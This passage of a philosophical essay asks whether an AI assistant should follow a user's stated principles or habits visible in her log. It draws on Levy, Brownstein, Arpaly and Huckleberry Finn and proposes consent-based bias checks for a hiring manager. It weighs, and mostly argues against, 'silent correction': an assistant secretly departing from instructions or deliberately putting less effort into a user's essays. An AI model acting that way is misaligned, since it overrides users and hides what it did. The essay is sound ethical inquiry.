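Levy thinks people are more strongly identified with their beliefs than with their implicit attitudes. Beliefs usually change when the evidence does and combine with other beliefs to support new conclusions. Implicit attitudes do this in some cases but not others. In one experiment he cites, participants learned that one invented group mostly behaved well and another mostly behaved badly. When the experimenters then said they had mixed up the groups, participants reversed their stated opinions, but their implicit attitudes stayed the same. In another experiment, people preferred sugar from a jar labeled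 as sucrose to sugar from a jar labeled "not poison", as if the word "not" made no difference.

Levy calls such states "patchy endorsements" in *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2014), but his term does not require that people accept them on reflection, as "endorsement" does here. He concludes that a sincere egalitarian with an implicit racial bias is emphatically not made a racist by her beliefs, though her bias perhaps makes her a little racist. He includes himself in this description because he scored as moderately biased on the Implicit Association Test.

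He argues in part that explicit attitudes predict behavior far better than implicit ones. That premise has not held up well for behavior toward social groups, where the review by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found the two kinds of measure about equally predictive. His point about evidence and inference doesn't depend on that premise.

Levy also doubts that people are responsible for what their implicit attitudes make them do. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he considers a man whose bias leads him to choose a man over a better qualified woman. If responsibility requires control, he is responsible only if he is sensitive to the considerations that make his choice sexist. His bias makes him insensitive to them, so Levy concludes that he lacks the necessary control.

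Michael Brownstein starts from emotions and reaches a different view. According to a review of *The Implicit Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that an attitude reflects on a person if it is one of her "cares", meaning a disposition to feel a connected set of emotions. Cares can conflict. Someone may care deeply about gender equality and also, perhaps without realizing it, have emotional responses that amount to caring about women as incompetent. On this view, the manager's uneasiness about the group could be as much a part of her as her commitment to merit.

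A reader of Brownstein's post *3. Implicitness and the Self* objects that people resolve such conflicts differently in different situations, which makes it hard to say which care is more central. The manager might be fair in the morning and unfair in the evening, and the assistant couldn't then tell from the log which behavior reflected who she really is.

Jules Holroyd and Daniel Kelly argue that implicit attitudes can be part of someone's character because she has indirect control over them. She can't decide to stop having them, but she can arrange her surroundings so that they have less effect. Levy replies that such control is too weak, because the techniques they cite have small effects and changes to implicit attitudes rarely last. His reply is less convincing for hiring, because the manager doesn't need to change her attitude if she can hide the names, write down her criteria in advance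 and give each resume the same two minutes.

None of these positions gives the assistant a reason to follow the log. On Levy's view, the habit is barely hers. It is hers if Brownstein is right, but her concern for merit is hers too, and she expressed only that concern in her instruction. Whether the habit is hers matters more for how she should regard herself and whether others may blame her.

In *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, Zheng recommends asking what burdens and duties it is appropriate to assign a person who acts on a bias, and setting aside whether the action reflects her agency. This approach suits the manager because, although she may not deserve blame for a habit she never noticed, she controls the interviews and could reread the 15 resumes in less than half an hour. Telling her about the pattern also weakens any later excuse, since once she knows about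 it and can easily prevent it, she can't say that it was outside her control.

### Huckleberry Finn

So far, the manager's stated principle has been better than her habit, which makes it easy to side with the principle. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* offers the opposite case. Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck sincerely believes what he has been taught, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards, he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

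Some philosophers read this as a conflict between Huck's moral principles and his sympathy. Nomy Arpaly thinks that reading gives him too little credit. In her view, spending time with Jim has made Huck increasingly aware that Jim is a person like himself. Huck protects Jim for that reason, which is the right one, even though he could not state it and it contradicts his official principles. She concludes that he deserves praise for the act, although he does not endorse it.

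Arpaly makes a similar point about rationality in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. In a passage quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she writes that "sometimes an agent is more rational for acting against her better judgment". This can happen when the judgment is badly mistaken.

A manager could resemble Huck. Suppose she tells the assistant to skip applicants without a degree because they never work out. But according to her log, she reads their applications carefully, often interviews them, and has hired several who did well. Her habit may come from years of seeing what such people can do, and her rule from something her first boss said. If so, an assistant that always followed her stated rule would help her act on the worse of her two attitudes.

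The example refutes the idea that endorsement makes an attitude better, but it doesn't show that unendorsed attitudes deserve more trust. Huck's response is good because it responds to Jim's humanity, while the original manager's habit responds to ethnicity, which has no bearing on merit. To tell the cases apart, the assistant has to judge which considerations are relevant to the decision, and it can't get that judgment from the log or from what the user endorses.

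Huck's case also shows a problem with telling users about their habits. If someone had pointed out to him that he kept protecting Jim and asked whether he approved, he would probably have said no and resolved to stop. Reflection would have led him to act on a terrible principle. Asking works well when the user's principles are decent, as the first manager's are. When they aren't, the assistant has to limit what it does with the answer to protect other people's interests.

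Arpaly judges what people do, but she doesn't recommend acting against one's best judgment. Similarly, the assistant can recognize that the second manager's habit is wiser than her rule without secretly following it. It can show her how the people without degrees turned out and ask whether she still wants the rule, which she can keep unless it is unlawful.

### A legal career

Now suppose a user tells an assistant she wants to become a lawyer and asks for help with her law school applications. Over several months, her messages suggest that she dreads the career. She puts off the essays, jokes about being trapped in an office until she is 65, and writes at length about a pottery class. Her choice of career won't harm anyone else, and not wanting to be a lawyer is nothing to be ashamed of.

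The argument from authority applies here too. She asked for help with her applications, so the assistant should help her and do it well.

Following the log would mean treating the dread as her real preference, perhaps by suggesting other careers whenever she mentions law. The concern about third parties no longer applies, but the evidence is still a reason not to do this. People may write to an assistant mostly when something is going badly. Suppose she dreads law on one day in five, and writes about it on 80% of those days but on only 10% of the others. Then she will dread law on two-thirds of the days she writes about it, even though she is content with her choice 80% of the time. She may also dread the admissions test rather than the career.

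Silent correction is much harder to defend here than in hiring. If the assistant put less effort into her essays or kept mentioning pottery studios, it would be interfering with her life purely for her own good, since there are no applicants to protect. She also never asked for this, whereas the manager did ask for a list based on merit.

Frankfurt's account still favors the future lawyer's stated aim, but Arpaly gives a reason to take the dread seriously. The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) discusses Arpaly's example of Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who feels dissatisfied and unmotivated but judges that she should continue. On Arpaly's account, Emily's feelings may come from good reasons to quit that she has not yet put together. If so, she might act more rationally by quitting than by following her best judgment. The future lawyer's dread could likewise be a response to something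 true about the work and about her.

Dread of legal work can be a reason not to do it, so it is worth mentioning to the user both as a possible source of error and because she might learn something from it about what is good for her. The manager could not learn anything comparable from her habit, because an applicant's ethnicity is not a reason to reject him.

Telling her "You've sounded unhappy about this lately" carries almost no risk of a false accusation. She can also judge that claim much better than the manager can judge a claim of bias. The remaining risk is that raising the subject will unsettle her, especially the night before a deadline. The assistant could finish the essay first, then ask once whether she would like to talk about her doubts.

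If she says she is sure, the assistant should drop the subject, even if it thinks she is wrong. She is free to make this choice because nobody else's interests limit it, whereas in the hiring case the assistant had to protect applicants whatever the manager answered.

### What a user could authorize in advance

Many of the objections to telling people about their attitudes arise because they didn't ask. A hiring assistant could instead offer an optional bias check before the manager opens any applications. It might have these terms:

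- **Question.** The assistant compares her reading times and invitation rates for equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups.
- **Data.** It uses only her hiring records, and no emails or private chats.
- **Threshold.** It reports nothing until it has enough evidence. With the same mix of applicants and the same spread in reading times, it would need nearly 120 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 18 seconds.
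- **Results.** It shows her what it measured and how uncertain the result is before she makes her final choices. Nobody else sees the results, and she can delete them along with any label the assistant derived from them.
- **Response.** She chooses in advance what should happen if there is a gap, such as hiding names or asking her to read certain resumes again.

She can consent to this check without knowing what it will find. She could also authorize a correction that she doesn't notice at the time. For example, she might ask the assistant to vary the order of applicants so that no group always comes last, and not to mention this in each round. This differs from silent correction because she chose the method and can look up what the assistant did.

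An advance choice is especially useful if bias depends on circumstances. Hangartner and colleagues found that a foreign background counted more heavily against jobseekers toward noon and in the evening, when recruiters reviewed resumes faster. The researchers think unconscious bias may be part of the reason. A manager who knows this could ask the assistant to hold any rejection she makes after five o'clock until the next morning. If she later wants to override the delay, she should be able to, but the assistant can first remind her why she set it up.

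The check requires data about applicants who haven't agreed to it. To compare ethnic groups, the assistant must know or guess each applicant's ethnicity, which is sensitive data in Europe. Guessing from names would also put some applicants in the wrong group. An employer could instead use ethnicity data that applicants volunteer for equality monitoring, kept separate from their applications. Or the manager could practice on invented resumes with randomly assigned names, as the Italian teachers did with the tests they graded. But she would know she was practicing and might read more carefully than usual.

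Her right to delete the results can also hurt applicants, who might need them to prove discrimination. But few managers would volunteer for a check that their employer could use against them. The employer can keep a separate record of who applied, who got an interview and on what criteria, and use it to audit the whole process. The manager should be able to delete her private results, because they concern her own habits, but not the employer's record, because it concerns how the company treated applicants.

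The future lawyer could use a similar arrangement with fewer conditions, because only her own interests are at stake. She might tell the assistant to help with her applications without comment until March, then show her everything she has written about law and ask whether she still wants to go.
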